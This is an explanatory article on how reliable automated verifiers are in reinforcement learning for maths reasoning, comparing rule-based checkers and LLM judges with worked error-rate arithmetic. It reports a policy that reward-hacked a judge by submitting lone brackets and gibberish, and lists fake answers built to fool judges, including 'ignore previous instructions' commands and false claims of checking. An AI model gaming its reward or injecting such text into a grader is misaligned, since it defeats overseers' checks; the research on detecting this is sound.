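# How reliable automated verifiers are in training: correct answers that rule-based checkers reject and wrong answers that LLM judges accept

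## How an answer becomes a reward, and how the check can err

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on problems whose answers a machine can check. The model attempts a problem, an automatic verifier marks the attempt right or wrong, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, where answer keys and test suites already exist. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes RLVR as the basis of most open reasoning models.

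No person grades the attempts, so the verifier's errors go straight into training. Programs that compare an answer with a stored one by fixed rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while language models acting as judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi found exceptions in both groups, and they attribute the direction of the error more to what a verifier checks and who built it than to whether it is a program or a language model.

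### From question to update

Training starts from a list of questions, each with a reference answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a typical list in *DeepSeek-R1*. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model on about 26,000 mathematics questions, from regional contests to international Olympiads, each with a number, an expression or an equation as its answer. The company left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

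The language model in training, called the policy, writes several complete responses, called rollouts, to each question. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per training step, which made 512 responses to grade at each step. A rollout can be tens of thousands of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes), but the policy has to put its final answer in a fixed place, usually inside a box in mathematics.

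The verifier looks for that box. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) divides a typical checker's work into extraction, normalisation and comparison. Suppose a rollout ends with 0.5 in the box and the reference answer is 1/2. The checker extracts the string "0.5", strips spaces and formatting commands, and tests whether what remains is equivalent to "1/2" under its rules. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The reasoning above the box does not affect this reward. DeepSeek added a second, equally weighted rule-based reward for placing the reasoning between prescribed tags, but did not constrain its content.

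The last step turns rewards into a change of the model. Most of the experiments on verifier error use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others on the same question. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, rollout i receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Every token of the rollout gets this same advantage. If the number is positive, the update raises the probability of those tokens, and if it is negative, the update lowers it. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and a penalty (the KL penalty) usually keeps the policy from drifting far from an earlier version of itself. The older algorithm PPO needs a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO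 takes the group's average as its yardstick and saves that network.

The formula does not account for mistaken rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, already warned that existing algorithms depend fully on the reward signal, although nobody can ensure that it is always reliable. Its example was a dataset of graded reasoning steps in which about 20% of the labels were wrong, despite careful work by trained annotators.

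### The origin of the method and the case for rules

The name comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate neural network, the reward model, learns from people's preferences between responses and then scores new ones. *Tülu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave 10 points for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Lambert and colleagues trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts, which covered school mathematics, competition mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can check. Their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH. Adding the reward model's score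 to the verified reward worked less well than the verified reward alone and seemed to introduce noise.

These gains were modest, and earlier work had also used answer matching to improve mathematical skill. The method spread after DeepSeek reported larger-scale results. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate, and its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

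Guo and colleagues used rules because "neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". Reward hacking means that the policy raises its reward by exploiting the verifier's errors instead of solving the task. They added that retraining a reward model takes computation and complicates the whole procedure. In a later training stage, they used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, where no rule exists, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), on the company's preceding model, had already called rule-based validation "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

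This argument is reasonable as far as exploitation goes, but it doesn't address the risk of rejecting correct answers. A checker that rejected every answer would be perfectly resistant to manipulation. The argument also depends on the choice of questions. DeepSeek's rules were dependable in part because the company kept to problems with short, definite answers and dropped those, such as proofs, that rules could not handle. For DeepSeek-V3, when the reference answer was free text, the company had a model decide whether the response matched it. For DeepSeek-R1, it also used a language model as a judge, but only to select data for later fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that pure reinforcement learning "depends on reliable reward signals", which are hard to construct for tasks such as writing.

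### Kinds of verifier

A rule-based checker is a program that uses hand-written rules to decide whether two answers are equivalent. The simplest ones compare strings, so they reject a correct answer of 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2, which is a false negative. Better checkers accept this pair because they convert both answers to numbers or pass them to an algebra program. Other pairs need context that the rules don't have. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples 0.5π and 90° in a geometry problem, and "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

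Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers. One checker in Xin's tests treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000. This tolerance is useful for rounded decimals, but it also lets through wrong answers to counting problems, which must be exact.

Errors can arise before any comparison. Before training Skywork-OR1, an open reasoning model, its developers examined by hand five rule-based mathematics checkers then in use, and they reported the faults in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025). One checker lost the exponent when it read a² from the box. Another sometimes stalled. Two more had higher rates of both false positives and false negatives, and even the fifth, Math-Verify, could fail on unusual formatting or on problems with several answers.

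For programming tasks, the verifier is a test suite that runs the policy's program and accepts it if the outputs are right. A wrong program passes if no test exposes its fault. For contest problems whose original tests were not public, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate tests. It discarded the tests that known correct solutions failed, then selected from the rest those that caught known incorrect solutions.

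An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether a response is correct, usually given the question and a reference answer. Reward models in human-feedback training, by contrast, score a response without a reference answer. A generative judge writes its reasoning before its verdict, while a discriminative judge outputs only the verdict. Either kind can match 180 minutes to 3 hours without a rule written for that conversion. But the judge reads text that the policy wrote, and that text can sway its verdict. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approve a response consisting only of a colon.

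Some developers use a hybrid verifier, which sends the responses that a rule-based checker rejects to an LLM judge. The judge can overturn a rejection but not an acceptance, so a hybrid verifier has at most as many false negatives as the rule-based checker alone, and at least as many false positives.

Gupta and Joshi's diagram of the training loop marks four places where things go wrong: the reference answer, which may be mistaken; the extraction of the answer and the configuration of the verifier; the checker, test suite or judge itself; and any access that lets the policy alter the verifier or its surroundings. The last is a different kind of problem. A policy that can overwrite its tests can earn reward however accurate those tests were, so the remedy is to lock the files. Below, "verifier error" means a wrong verdict from a verifier that the policy has not tampered with.

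### Error rates

Whether a verdict is wrong depends on what the reward was supposed to measure. In most of the research, that was the correctness of the final answer, so a right answer reached through faulty reasoning counts as correct. Every response falls into one of the table's four cells. The table uses invented numbers for a checker that has graded 1,000 responses, of which 600 are correct.

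| | Verifier accepts (reward 1) | Verifier rejects (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Response is correct** | 540 true positives | 60 false negatives |
| **Response is wrong** | 4 false positives | 396 true negatives |

The false negative rate is the share of correct responses that the verifier rejects, here 60 of 600, or 10%. Recall is one minus this rate, 90%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts, 4 of 400, or 1%. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, 540 of 544, or 99.3%. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the two error rates as conditional probabilities:

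$$\text{false positive rate} = P(\tilde{R}=1 \mid R^*=0), \qquad \text{false negative rate} = P(\tilde{R}=0 \mid R^*=1)$$

where R* is the reward the response deserves and R̃ the reward it gets. Subtracting both rates from one gives Youden's index J, a single figure for how informative the verifier is.

The false negative rate is easy to confuse with the share of rejected responses that are in fact correct. In the table, that share is 60 of 456, or 13.2%. It has the same numerator as the false negative rate, but its denominator is everything the checker rejected, which in the table is mostly wrong answers. The share therefore changes with the policy's ability even when the checker stays the same. If a strong policy gets 900 of 1,000 responses right, a checker with the same 10% false negative rate and 1% false positive rate rejects 90 correct responses and 99 wrong ones, and the share rises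 to 47.6%. If a weak policy gets only 100 right, the checker rejects 10 correct responses and 891 wrong ones, and the share is 1.1%. Precision also changes with the policy. For the weak policy, the checker accepts 90 correct responses and 9 wrong ones, so precision falls to 90.9% even though the false positive rate is unchanged.

The best-known statistic on rule-based checkers is that about 38% of the rejected responses in one large sample were correct. Cai and colleagues describe it accurately in their text but label it a false negative rate in their opening figure, and Xin also refers to "false-negative rates near 38%". The actual false negative rate could be far lower or higher, and it can't be calculated from the rejections alone because it also depends on how many correct responses the checker accepted. Cai and colleagues do include that number when they estimate the rate during their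 own training runs. They send a random sample of rejections to a small LLM judge, scale up the number it overturns to estimate the false negatives, and count the accepted responses as true positives.

That procedure relies on the judge being right. Some reliance of this kind is unavoidable, because a training log records only the verdicts, not whether they are correct. Measuring an error rate therefore requires a second source of truth: a person, a stronger model, or answers whose correctness is known by construction. Both error rates are also averages over many responses, so the same rate can come from random errors or from errors tied to a notation or phrase that a policy can learn to avoid or produce.

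### One wrong verdict in a group of eight

If three of eight rollouts on one question are correct and the verifier judges all of them correctly, the rewards are three ones and five zeros. Their mean is 0.375 and their standard deviation 0.484, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77.

If the checker rejects one of the three correct rollouts, say because the rollout writes 0.5 and the reference answer is 1/2, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433. The rejected rollout gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58, the same as the five wrong rollouts, and the update makes its tokens less likely. The two accepted rollouts get (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, which is more than they would have got from a perfect verifier. The policy still learns to solve the problem, since two correct solutions gain probability, but the update also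 pushes it towards writing fractions.

The damage is different when the question is hard and only one of the eight rollouts in the group is correct. If the checker rejects that rollout, all eight rewards are zero, and so is every difference from the mean. The formula then divides zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero, so the policy learns nothing from the question even though it found the answer. Some training recipes remove such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for instance, uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps a group only if the verifier has accepted at least one rollout and rejected at least one. Gupta and Joshi note that groups with identical rewards are common even under a correct verifier, so the loss is hard to spot from the rewards alone. A question that the policy solved but the checker rejected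 gets the same rewards as a question that the policy failed.

For rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on how many rollouts the verifier accepts. If it accepts k of the G rollouts in a group, each accepted rollout gets √((G − k)/k) and each rejected one gets −√(k/(G − k)). Rollouts with the rarer verdict get the larger weight, so some verifier errors do much more harm than others.

| Actual group of eight | Verifier's mistake | Accepted | Advantage of accepted rollouts | Advantage of rejected rollouts |
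|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, 5 wrong | none | 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 3 correct, 5 wrong | rejects one correct | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 correct, 7 wrong | rejects the correct one | 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 8 correct | rejects one | 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 wrong | accepts one | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

On an easy question, where all eight rollouts are correct, a perfect verifier would leave the policy unchanged. A single false negative gives a correct response an advantage of −2.65, more than four times the −0.58 in the example with three correct rollouts. This will happen often once a policy has mastered most of its training questions, if the checker tends to reject one of the ways the policy writes answers.

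A false positive has its greatest effect on questions that the policy cannot solve. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the verifier rejects them all, there is again nothing to learn. But if it accepts one by mistake, that response gets +2.65, twice what a correct response gets when three of eight are right. If the verifier accepted 10,001 for 10,000, the policy learns little that it can apply to other questions. If an LLM judge accepted a stock opening phrase with no answer after it, the policy can reuse that phrase on any question, and the update makes it more likely to do so.

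## Rule-based checkers and LLM judges in one study of maths training

Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of verifier on the same stored answers and then trained a model with each. Most audits of verifiers leave open whether a verifier that grades stored answers better also makes a better reward. In these experiments, it often did not. A judge fine-tuned for accuracy ended up rewarding answers that were just single symbols or strings of random characters.

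### What the rules reject

The stored answers were 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics datasets: MATH, DeepScaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each response by judging whether the answer extracted from it was equivalent to the reference answer. GPT-4o was also given the question but did not have to solve it. Huang and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 between its labels and those of human annotators. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement.

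The study tested three rule-based checkers: one from verl, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning; one from the evaluation code for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models; and Math-Verify, a library from Hugging Face. They differ in which variations of form they tolerate. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), which proposes a reward that combines rules with a learned score, compares several such programs on individual answers. A simple script, math.py, rejected "f(x) = 2x" when the policy put exactly that expression in a box, while a second script from verl and the Math-Verify library both accepted it. Math-Verify had trouble with answers made of separate ranges and with problems that have several valid tuples.

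On responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, all three checkers had an average precision above 99%. Their recall was lower and varied with both the checker and the dataset:

| Recall of the checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
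| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The average recall of 86% and the low of 0.78 on Skywork-OR1 are therefore both results for the Verl checker. A developer training on DeepScaleR could cut the false negative rate from 14% to 6% by switching from Verl to Math-Verify. The rule-based checkers did much worse on general-science questions, where recall ranged from 0.35 to 0.58 depending on the checker. At a recall of 0.35, a checker rejects nearly two in three correct answers.

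Some of the rejected answers differed from the reference only in notation. One question asked for the number of points where the diagonals of a polygon with n sides intersect. The reference answer was the binomial coefficient "n choose 4", and the response was the same quantity written out as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

Recall also fell as the model that wrote the answers got stronger. This is a problem for training, which is meant to make the policy stronger. False negatives have the largest effect on questions that the policy nearly always solves, so as the policy improves, the checker's mistakes become both more frequent and more harmful.

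These recall figures depend on how GPT-4o judged whether answers were equivalent. If it was too lenient, some of the answers counted as false negatives were actually wrong, and the rules reject fewer correct answers than the table shows. The human check makes a large error of this kind unlikely for ordinary answers. The precision figures are more reliable, because few answers that pass a strict program are likely to be wrong.

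A smaller check by Cai and colleagues found the same asymmetry. They graded 500 answers that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written to the MATH-500 benchmark. Their rule-based checker made 52 false negatives and no false positives. Their LLM judge made 81 false negatives and 168 false positives, so it was wrong on 249 of the 500. They express the errors as shares of all 500 answers (10.4% for the rules' false negatives, 33.6% for the judge's false positives), which makes both error rates look lower than they are under the definitions above. But the counts are enough to put a ceiling on the judge's Youden's index. If W of the answers were wrong and C were correct, the index is

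$$J = 1 - \frac{168}{W} - \frac{81}{C}, \qquad W + C = 500$$

and no split of the 500 makes it greater than about 0.04. On these answers the judge was hardly more informative than a coin. One of the responses it accepted ended in a row of empty boxes.

### Judges on the rejected answers

The judges in Huang and colleagues' study look far better than that when scored on all the stored answers. Nearly all had a precision above 94% on every dataset. However, most of those answers were correct, and most correct answers match the reference closely enough for a program to detect the match. Huang and colleagues therefore also scored the judges on the answers that the rules had rejected, where a second check would matter in training.

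On these answers DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general-purpose reasoning model, had an average recall of 0.49 and a precision of 0.68. It found about half of the correct answers that the rules had missed, and about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. General-verifier, a model of similar size fine-tuned to check answers in many disciplines, did best, with a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.90.

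A hybrid verifier uses a judge for these cases only. On DeepScaleR, Math-Verify recognised 93.5% of the correct answers and missed 6.5%. The small reasoning model recovered about half of the missed ones, which raised the recall of the pair to 96.8%. Used alone on the same dataset, that model had a recall of only 77.4%, well below that of the rules, so the hybrid needs both parts. The averages over the four datasets were:

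| Verifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 0.995 | 0.929 |
| with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.980 | 0.957 |
| with a fine-tuned version of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.981 | 0.968 |
| with general-verifier | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| with xVerify-3B | 0.994 | 0.981 |

Of the judges in the table, xVerify-3B is discriminative and the others are generative. Every hybrid recovers a good part of the missing recall with what looks like a small loss of precision. With the untuned reasoning model, the share of wrong answers among those accepted rises from about 0.5% to 2%. That is still low, but it is an average over a competent model's real attempts at the problems, and a policy in training may not keep writing such answers.

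### Training with rules and with a hybrid

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on the DeepScaleR questions. hkust-nlp's *RL-Verifier-Pitfalls* (2025), the research group's public collection of models and data for the study, includes a training set of about 40,000 rows. At each step the model generated eight responses to each of 1,024 questions, so the verifier graded 8,192 responses. The training used no KL penalty. A run took about three days on 32 H100 processors.

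The trained model averaged 55.0 on six mathematics benchmarks with Math-Verify alone and 57.3 with the hybrid of Math-Verify and the untuned R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer because the LLM judge has to write out its reasoning for each answer that the rules reject.

Another comparison suggests that training with rules alone wasted data. SimpleRL-Zoo, an earlier model trained from the same base model on an easier dataset a tenth the size, had already scored 54.5. The larger, harder dataset therefore added almost nothing when only rules graded the answers. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement with the hybrid to questions whose answers the rules could not parse.

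A gain of 2.3 points from one run of each kind is weak evidence that the hybrid is better. The first version of the paper, from May 2025, gives scores for each benchmark at the best checkpoint of each run, with averages of 55.1 for the rules and 58.3 for the hybrid. About two thirds of that difference came from two contests. On the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, the score rose from 62.5 to 70.0, or three more correct answers out of 40. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 30 questions, it rose from 15.3 to 20.4. Scores on GSM8K and OlympiadBench, the two larger sets of school and olympiad problems, rose by half a point or less.

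The benchmark scores also came from a rule-based checker, which can reject correct answers just as the rule-based reward can. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the benchmarks instead, the averages rose to 58.4 for the model trained with rules and 60.4 for the one trained with the hybrid, and the gap narrowed from 3.2 points to 2.0. The largest change was on Minerva Math, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, where even the untrained base model rose from 25.7 to 39.0. On that benchmark, the hybrid-trained model led the rule-trained one by 41.2 to 37.5 under the rule-based checker but trailed it by 50.0 to 53.3 under GPT-4o. Changing the grader moved the scores about as much as changing the reward did. The hybrid reward probably helped, since the model trained with it had the higher average under both graders, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

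Better verification may also help little on the DeepScaleR dataset. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which later compared training with rules and with judges, found that a strong judge matters most when the answers are hard to verify. It describes DeepScaleR as rich in numerical answers from mathematics contests, the kind that rules handle best. It also tested verifiers on 168 answers chosen as harder cases. The largest judge it recommends, the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the correct label on 95% of them.

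### The judge that training broke

A judge that recovers half of the missing answers adds two points, so one that recovers more should add more. Huang and colleagues tried to build a better judge by fine-tuning R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on a selection of its own judgements. They took 1,000 DeepScaleR questions that were not in the test set and had the 32-billion-parameter model answer each one eight times. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the small model then judged each answer eight times. The researchers kept the judgements that agreed with GPT-4o and removed duplicates, which left about 20,000 examples. They hoped that training on these would also stop the model from deliberating at length over simple comparisons.

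Fine-tuning raised the judge's recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 on the answers in the static test that the rules had rejected. But training with the fine-tuned judge as the second half of a hybrid verifier led to a final score of 55.6, barely above the 55.0 with rules alone and below the 57.3 with the judge before fine-tuning.

To find out why, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from the training data at each saved checkpoint, had the policy answer them, and had GPT-4o grade the answers. For most of the run, this "oracle" reward stayed close to the training reward from the hybrid verifier. Near iteration 450, the training reward rose sharply but the oracle reward did not. Accuracy on the benchmarks then fell, and training collapsed. The two rewards did not diverge in the runs with the rules alone or with the untuned judge.

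The policy had stopped answering the questions. Many of its final answers were a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, and others were long strings of meaningless characters. The rules correctly rejected these answers and so passed them to the judge, which accepted them.

The judge's written reasoning shows how such an acceptance can happen. One problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30. The reference answer was 0.3, and the policy submitted only the bracket. The judge described the submission as a set containing the single element 0.3, a number it had taken from the reference answer in its prompt. It then argued that a set with one element is equivalent to the number inside it, and declared the answers equivalent.

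Training can favour a trick like this even if it works only some of the time. In a later test, the fine-tuned judge accepted isolated symbols on 29.5% of questions. If that rate were the same for every question, a rollout with just a symbol would earn more reward on average than a real attempt to solve the problem wherever the policy's success rate was below 29.5%. DeepScaleR contains many hard contest problems, so there would be many such questions. The update then raises the probability of the symbol on all questions, including those the policy could have solved. The reward rose more sharply than it would have if the symbols had kept working only 29.5% of the time, so the policy presumably went on to find particular characters and strings that the judge accepted more often.

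The damage came late in the run, after the policy had learned about as much mathematics from the fine-tuned judge as from the untuned one. In the paper's first version, which reports the best checkpoint of each run, the model trained with the fine-tuned judge averaged 59.9 when GPT-4o graded the benchmarks, against 60.4 with the untuned judge. A developer who kept the best checkpoint from the fine-tuned judge's run would have lost little, but would have needed an independent evaluation to identify it, because the training reward reached higher values after the policy stopped solving problems.

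### Thirteen ways to fool a judge

Huang and colleagues then tested whether other judges had the same weakness. They wrote 13 kinds of fake answer, including empty symbols, gibberish (random strings of 1,000 characters), bare words such as "Correct", commands to ignore previous instructions, imitations of system messages, and short texts claiming that someone had checked the answer step by step. For each of 471 DeepScaleR problems, they picked one example of every kind at random and gave each to the judge with the real question and reference answer. None of the roughly 6,100 fake answers contained a solution, so every acceptance was a false positive.

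| Judge | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Claims to have checked | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.4% | 0.4% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 5.5% | 77.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 9.8% | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6% | 20.8% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fine-tuned | 29.5% | 10.6% | 27.6% | 18.8% |
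| general-verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

The two xVerify models, both discriminative, were the most resistant, each accepting at most 1.1% of any kind of fake answer. The generative judges ranged from fairly resistant to very easy to fool. The worst case was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which accepted 77.9% of the fake answers whose only support was a statement that they had been checked. Other researchers have found similar weaknesses in much larger judges.

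Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasoning that a generative judge writes before its verdict, which a suitable phrase in the answer can steer. A discriminative judge writes no such reasoning. This explanation fits the answers that claim to have been checked, because the claim gives the judge a reason to accept them. It fits the bracket less directly, since a bracket gives no such reason, but there too the judge reached the wrong verdict through several sentences of reasoning.

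Still, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the xVerify models had been fine-tuned on about 190,000 examples from many benchmarks, more than nine times as many as Huang and colleagues used for their own judge. A cleaner test would train the same model on the same examples twice, once with reasoning before the verdict and once without. Reasoning alone also cannot explain the failures, since another judge, Qwen2.5-7B, writes out its reasoning and accepted only 3.7% of the fakes. The mathematical versions of Qwen2.5 accepted about four times as many fakes as the general version at 1.5 billion parameters, and about six times as many at 7 billion. Specialising in mathematics seems to have made these models worse at noticing that an answer was missing.

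Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with a discriminative judge, xVerify-3B, combined with the rules. They used the same procedure, and the policy did not hack the judge, a result that Gupta and Joshi's survey also records. This is better evidence than the probe alone, because the probe's 13 kinds of fake answer came from the researchers' imagination and one failed run, whereas a policy in training can find weaknesses outside that list. However, this was only one run, and a trigger may exist that the policy did not find in a few hundred iterations. Resistance to hacking also doesn't guarantee a large gain. In the xVerify developers' own training comparison, using their judge instead of Math-Verify improved results by less than a point.

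### Static accuracy and usefulness in training

The study's argument centres on the contrast between the untuned judge and its fine-tuned version, which was more accurate on stored answers but failed in training. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the judge more vulnerable. The probe supports this on average, as acceptance of fake answers rose from 12.3% to 18.8%. But the results are mixed for the two kinds of fake answer that the policy used. Acceptance of empty symbols rose only from 23.6% to 29.5%, and acceptance of gibberish fell from 20.8% to 10.6%. These rates suggest that the untuned judge was also easy to fool, yet the policy never exploited it.

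The prompts may be one reason. The untuned judge received only the two answers, with instructions to reject nonsensical answers and a random string as an example. The fine-tuned judge also received the original question, but its prompt had no such warning. The warning can't have been very effective, since the untuned judge still accepted a fifth of the gibberish in the probe, and xVerify-3B rejected nearly all the fakes without it. But because both the fine-tuning and the prompt changed between the stable run and the one that collapsed, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the failure.

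Chance may also explain why only one of the three runs collapsed. Each training curve in the study comes from a single run, understandably, since a run takes 32 processors three days. A policy has to produce a trigger by chance before training can reinforce it, so whether this happens in time depends partly on luck. Gupta and Joshi cite another experiment in which a policy trained against a judge collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed. If the runs with the untuned judge, the fine-tuned judge and xVerify-3B had each had an even chance of collapse, the probability of exactly one collapse would have been 3/8, so the result would not have been unusual. The probe makes equal chances implausible for xVerify-3B, which was dozens of times harder to fool, but it does not settle whether the other two judges' runs were equally likely to collapse.

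The study's reliance on GPT-4o is a different kind of weakness. GPT-4o labelled the stored answers, selected the examples for fine-tuning, served as the oracle during training and regraded the benchmarks. Any bias in how it judges equivalence would affect all four steps, and none of the comparisons would reveal it. The human check found a kappa of 0.93, but it covered ordinary answers, and agreement may be lower for brackets and random characters. Gupta and Joshi report that GPT-4o itself accepts answers with no content 14.6% of the time on average.

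This doesn't undermine the main finding of reward hacking. If GPT-4o accepted some of the fakes, the oracle reward was too high, and the true gap between the two rewards was wider than measured. Readers can also tell without GPT-4o that a bracket is not an answer. But the study could have missed hacking in the runs that looked healthy, because a policy that learned to write something that both the judge and GPT-4o wrongly accept would have raised both rewards together.

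*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using tasks for which an exact verifier exists. It argues that earlier researchers had to infer reward hacking from benchmarks, probes and anecdotes because they didn't know the true reward of individual rollouts. Its experiments train policies against deliberately degraded verifiers while an exact one records each rollout's true reward. Training with a verifier that erred towards acceptance led to lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every repetition, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. A second verifier, which also erred towards acceptance but had a different fault, lowered true reward even more. These results don't show whether fine-tuning broke Huang and colleagues' judge, but they make it less likely that the collapse itself was a chance result or an artefact of GPT-4o's grading.

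*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) later supported this distinction between accuracy and usefulness by comparing corrections to a faulty verifier over ten random seeds. Two corrections that removed the same number of errors led to policies whose true accuracy differed by as much as 38 points. A static test would have scored the two corrected verifiers as equally good, because precision and recall count the remaining errors without regard to which ones a policy can learn to produce. Similarly, 2% of the acceptances by Huang and colleagues' hybrid were mistaken, but that figure was little help in predicting what would happen once the policy began to submit brackets.

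## Correct answers among the rejections in the Big-Math dataset

On average, the three rule-based checkers in Huang and colleagues' study rejected between 7% and 14% of the correct mathematical answers they graded. Other researchers often quote a figure of 38% from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026. That figure has a different denominator, and after allowing for this, the two results agree fairly well. *TinyV* reports a search for correct answers among a checker's rejections and a training experiment in which a small language model rechecks rejected answers.

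### Sampling and labelling

Xu and colleagues took their questions from Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems with reference answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a relative of the models in Huang and colleagues' study, answered each question four times, producing over a million responses. Prime Verifier, a rule-based program that recognises some equivalent expressions as well as identical strings, checked the answers. Xu and colleagues kept the rejected responses that had a boxed answer, which left 226,000 responses to 95,000 different questions.

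Two language models then rechecked the rejected answers using the question and the reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its verdict directly, and Grok-3-mini reasoned first. A response counted as a false negative only if both models judged it correct. About 87,000 responses, or 38.5% of the rejections, met this criterion, and 40,000 of the 95,000 questions had at least one false negative.

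Requiring both models to agree lowers the count. The prompt tends to raise it, because it tells the models to look for false negatives and all four of its worked examples are correct answers. A manual check suggests that this led the models to accept few wrong answers. Of 200 responses drawn at random from the 87,000, only one was wrong, because part of its answer was missing. The check did not cover the other 139,000 rejections, so it doesn't measure how many correct answers the two models overlooked.

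### What 38% is a share of

*TinyV* states in its abstract that "over 38% of model-generated responses suffer from false negatives". The body of the paper shows that the 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses only, which is also how Gupta and Joshi report it. The 87,000 false negatives are less than 9% of the million or more responses that the model generated.

The false negative rate is the share of correct responses that were rejected, so neither number measures it, but the sampling design allows a rough estimate. Of a million responses, about 774,000 were not among the rejections. If nearly all of those had a boxed answer and were correct, the checker rejected 87,000 of 861,000 correct responses, or about 10%. If 100,000 of the 774,000 had no boxed answer, the estimate would rise slightly, to 11.4%. Both estimates fall within the range that Huang and colleagues found for other checkers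 on other questions.

A rate of about 10% can produce a share of 38% because the model that wrote the answers was good at these problems. Let p be the policy's accuracy, β the checker's false negative rate and α its false positive rate. The share of correct answers among the rejections is then

$$s = \frac{p\,\beta}{p\,\beta + (1-p)(1-\alpha)}$$

and with no false positives this simplifies to

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \beta \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

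The odds that a rejected answer is correct equal the false negative rate times the odds that the policy answers correctly.

If a policy gets 800 of 1,000 answers right, a checker with a 14% false negative rate and no false positives rejects 112 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, so 36% of the answers it rejects are correct. If the policy gets only 300 right, the checker rejects 42 correct answers and 700 wrong ones, so only 6% of the answers it rejects are correct. The table gives this percentage for other policies and includes a calculation that works backwards from the published 38.5%.

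| Accuracy of the policy | Correct answers among rejections, if the false negative rate is 14% | False negative rate that would produce a share of 38.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.7% | impossible |
| 50% | 12.3% | 62.6% |
| 70% | 24.6% | 26.8% |
| 80% | 35.9% | 15.7% |
| 90% | 55.8% | 7.0% |
| 95% | 72.7% | 3.3% |

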